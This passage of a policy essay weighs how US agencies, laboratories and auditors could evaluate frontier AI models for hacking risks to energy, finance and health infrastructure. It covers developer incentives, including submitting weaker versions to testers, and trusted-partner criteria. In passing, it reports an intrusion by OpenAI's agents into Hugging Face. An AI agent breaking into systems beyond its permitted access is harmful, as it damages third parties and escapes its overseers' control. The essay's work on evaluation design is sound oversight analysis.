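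Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable, since the centers already have contracts, staff and secure rooms. A 30-day window has about 21 working days, so two full evaluations, one after the other, would leave each team roughly ten. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by inspecting the benchmark before any model arrives and repeating a sample of the runs at the same time as the NSA's team. Checking the tasks in advance would probably catch more errors than repeating every run, because a flawed task gives the same wrong answer each time.

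The Federation also recommends that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners, the organisations that get early access to a covered model. No public criteria exist now. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the only companies that have read the wider framework are big ones, and that groups on both the left and the right want it published.

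The proposed criteria would be "function-based", meaning they would depend on what an organisation does, and this could help small operators considerably. For example, a criterion such as maintaining the records software of at least 100 hospitals would favour the software's supplier, whose repairs would also protect small hospitals that could never be trusted partners themselves. A criterion based on size might instead favour a large hospital chain, which would use the model to find flaws in its own network. Function-based criteria would also strengthen the case for including makers of industrial controllers, which Anthropic's Project Glasswing seems to have left out at first.

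### What a developer risks by cooperating

Developers submit models voluntarily, but they know that the government can restrict a model anyway. Commerce Department export controls kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting system as de facto licensing. CAISI, which had apparently just tested the technology, is also part of Commerce, so a developer could reasonably wonder whether showing a model to one office there would lead another to restrict it.

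Simple arithmetic shows when this fear should matter. Let q be the chance of a restriction if the developer submits a model for testing, and r the chance if it doesn't. Let L be the loss from a restriction, and B the other benefits of testing, such as an early warning about flaws or a better chance of government contracts. Submitting the model pays off if

B > (q − r) × L

Suppose a restriction would cost the company $500 million, and the chance of one is 10% if officials test the model and 4% if they don't. Testing then adds $30 million to the company's expected costs, so its benefits must exceed that amount to be worthwhile for the company. If officials are instead more likely to restrict models they haven't tested, and the two probabilities are reversed, testing saves the company an expected $30 million before any other benefits.

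The June case suggests that the difference between q and r may be small, because CAISI's results reportedly had little effect on the decision. But it also suggests that cooperating gives a company little protection, which makes testing less attractive. Both conclusions are weakly supported because they rest on a single case.

Cooperation at least partly survived the June action. Anthropic, which had lost most from it, still reported its cryptographic findings to the government later in the year. But outsiders can't know what the companies chose not to report, and hiding a threat to the world's encryption would have been unusually dangerous for them. The government also has considerable leverage. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists procurement, research funding and export controls among the pressures that could leave developers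 little choice. The companies have some influence too. According to the same article, the White House accepted their request not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a model during development.

A company that wants to avoid trouble without openly refusing a test can submit an early version that is weaker than the final one, or stop looking for a dangerous ability, since it can't report what it hasn't measured. The encryption case gives companies a motive to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, and the NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings. A source in Geo News said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, reporting the finding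 set Anthropic back by about two-thirds of its lead.

There is a partial solution in aviation. American pilots can report their own safety mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and promptly reporting an unintentional violation can protect them from a penalty. A body that tests AI models could likewise keep its results separate from the office that issues restrictions. The separation couldn't be complete, because no government would ignore a test in which a model blacked out a simulated city. But officials could state in advance which results would lead to a restriction, and give the developer time to fix the problem and have the model retested.

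On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked how the administration would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would also suit test results, because the sector agency could send the unclassified part to operators at once.

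### Outside auditors and more test sites

On 29 September the White House published an accord of voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the accord as telling companies to police themselves. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

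The companies choose and pay these auditors, a familiar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued in September that safety claims about AI still relied entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they had selected. Confidentiality agreements can also limit what an assessor says in public. At OpenAI's invitation, METR investigated an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's president told Congress that it could publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but that nondisclosure agreements covered other parts of the work.

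An auditor inside the company could make government tests more reliable, though they would be a poor substitute for a power engineer with a test substation. The auditor could check that the company sent the testers the version it planned to release, switched off all the filters it had promised to switch off, and reported dangerous results from its own tests. None of these checks requires a clearance. They would address ways a company could avoid a test without openly refusing it, provided that the auditor could report to the testers as well as to the company.

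In a letter of 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to make CAISI, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy federal testing sites for dangers including advanced hacking and threats to critical infrastructure. They also wanted universities, independent researchers and qualified companies to take part. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the letter and mentions no equivalent site for finance or health. The proposal would therefore help most in energy, where the public evidence of capacity is already strongest. The letter is only a request and creates no duty or budget.

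### Three ways to organise the tests

The agencies could divide the work in three main ways. One central body could run every test on its own ranges. Each sector could have a laboratory with its own access to the models. Or a central body could hold the models and run them against ranges that the sector laboratories own. The table assumes five developers and three sectors.

| | One central tester | Sector laboratories with their own access | Central tester using laboratories' ranges |
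|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements needed | 5 with developers | 15 with developers | 5 with developers, 3 with laboratories |
| Teams that hold unreleased, unfiltered models | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Who builds the sector ranges | The central tester | Each laboratory | Each laboratory |
| Who explains the result to operators | The central tester, through a sector agency | Each laboratory, with its sector agency | The laboratory that owns the range, with its sector agency |
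| Main weakness | Little sector knowledge | Heavy demands on developers | Hard to connect a secret model to outside equipment |

A single central tester is simplest for developers and can compare every model in the same way. The NSA and CAISI are the obvious American candidates, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new Commerce Department research center that could compete with industry for staff. But any of them would need specialists in finance, health and energy, and would have to simulate a bank, a hospital and a power grid, then rebuild the simulations as models improved. A central tester is therefore likely to rely on generic tests, as the classified benchmark probably does.

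Laboratories with their own access would know their sectors much better, so they could notice effects that a general hacker would miss, such as a relay that trips too late. They could also test on their own schedule. But every developer would have to support three test teams, possibly during the same 30 days, and trust three organisations with an unfiltered model. Each team would also need enough computing power and people who understand AI agents. PNNL and Anthropic showed in 2025 that one laboratory and one developer can work together well, but their work was a research project using a model already on the market.

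The best compromise seems to be for a central team to run the model against the laboratories' ranges. Before a model arrives, the laboratory and the sector agency build the range and agree on what counts as harm. The central team then connects the model, with its filters off, and runs the attacks while the laboratory's engineers watch and reset the equipment. Afterwards, the central team compares the model with earlier ones, and the laboratory drafts a classified account of the attack and an open list of what operators should do. Because the same engineers write both, the open list is more likely to be useful to a small utility.

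The laboratory can send the central tester a copy of a software range. For physical equipment, the tester could bring the model to the laboratory on a locked server, or the two sites could be linked by a private connection with no route to the internet. Either option would need approval from both organisations' security staff, which could easily take longer than the test. The organisations should make these arrangements and practise with a model already on the market before they need to test an unreleased one.

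The arrangement would also concentrate access in one place. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute, and under this arrangement every sector's tests of that model could have stopped at once. A laboratory with its own access to at least some models would be a backup, and could repeat a sample of the central team's runs as one of the independent assessors that Liu proposes.

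Agreeing on the central body may be harder than connecting the equipment. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that naming a federal lead for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war. This is less of a problem in Britain, where AISI already does this work and the NCSC advises it. But AISI still depends on American companies, and Conner asks whether the secret US framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. The framework had not stopped all such sharing by November, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra just before its public release.

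The energy sector could adopt shared ranges soonest, because the laboratories already own the equipment. For finance, a central bank would first have to supply a copy of its payment system. For health, ARPA-H's teams would first have to finish their simulated hospitals.
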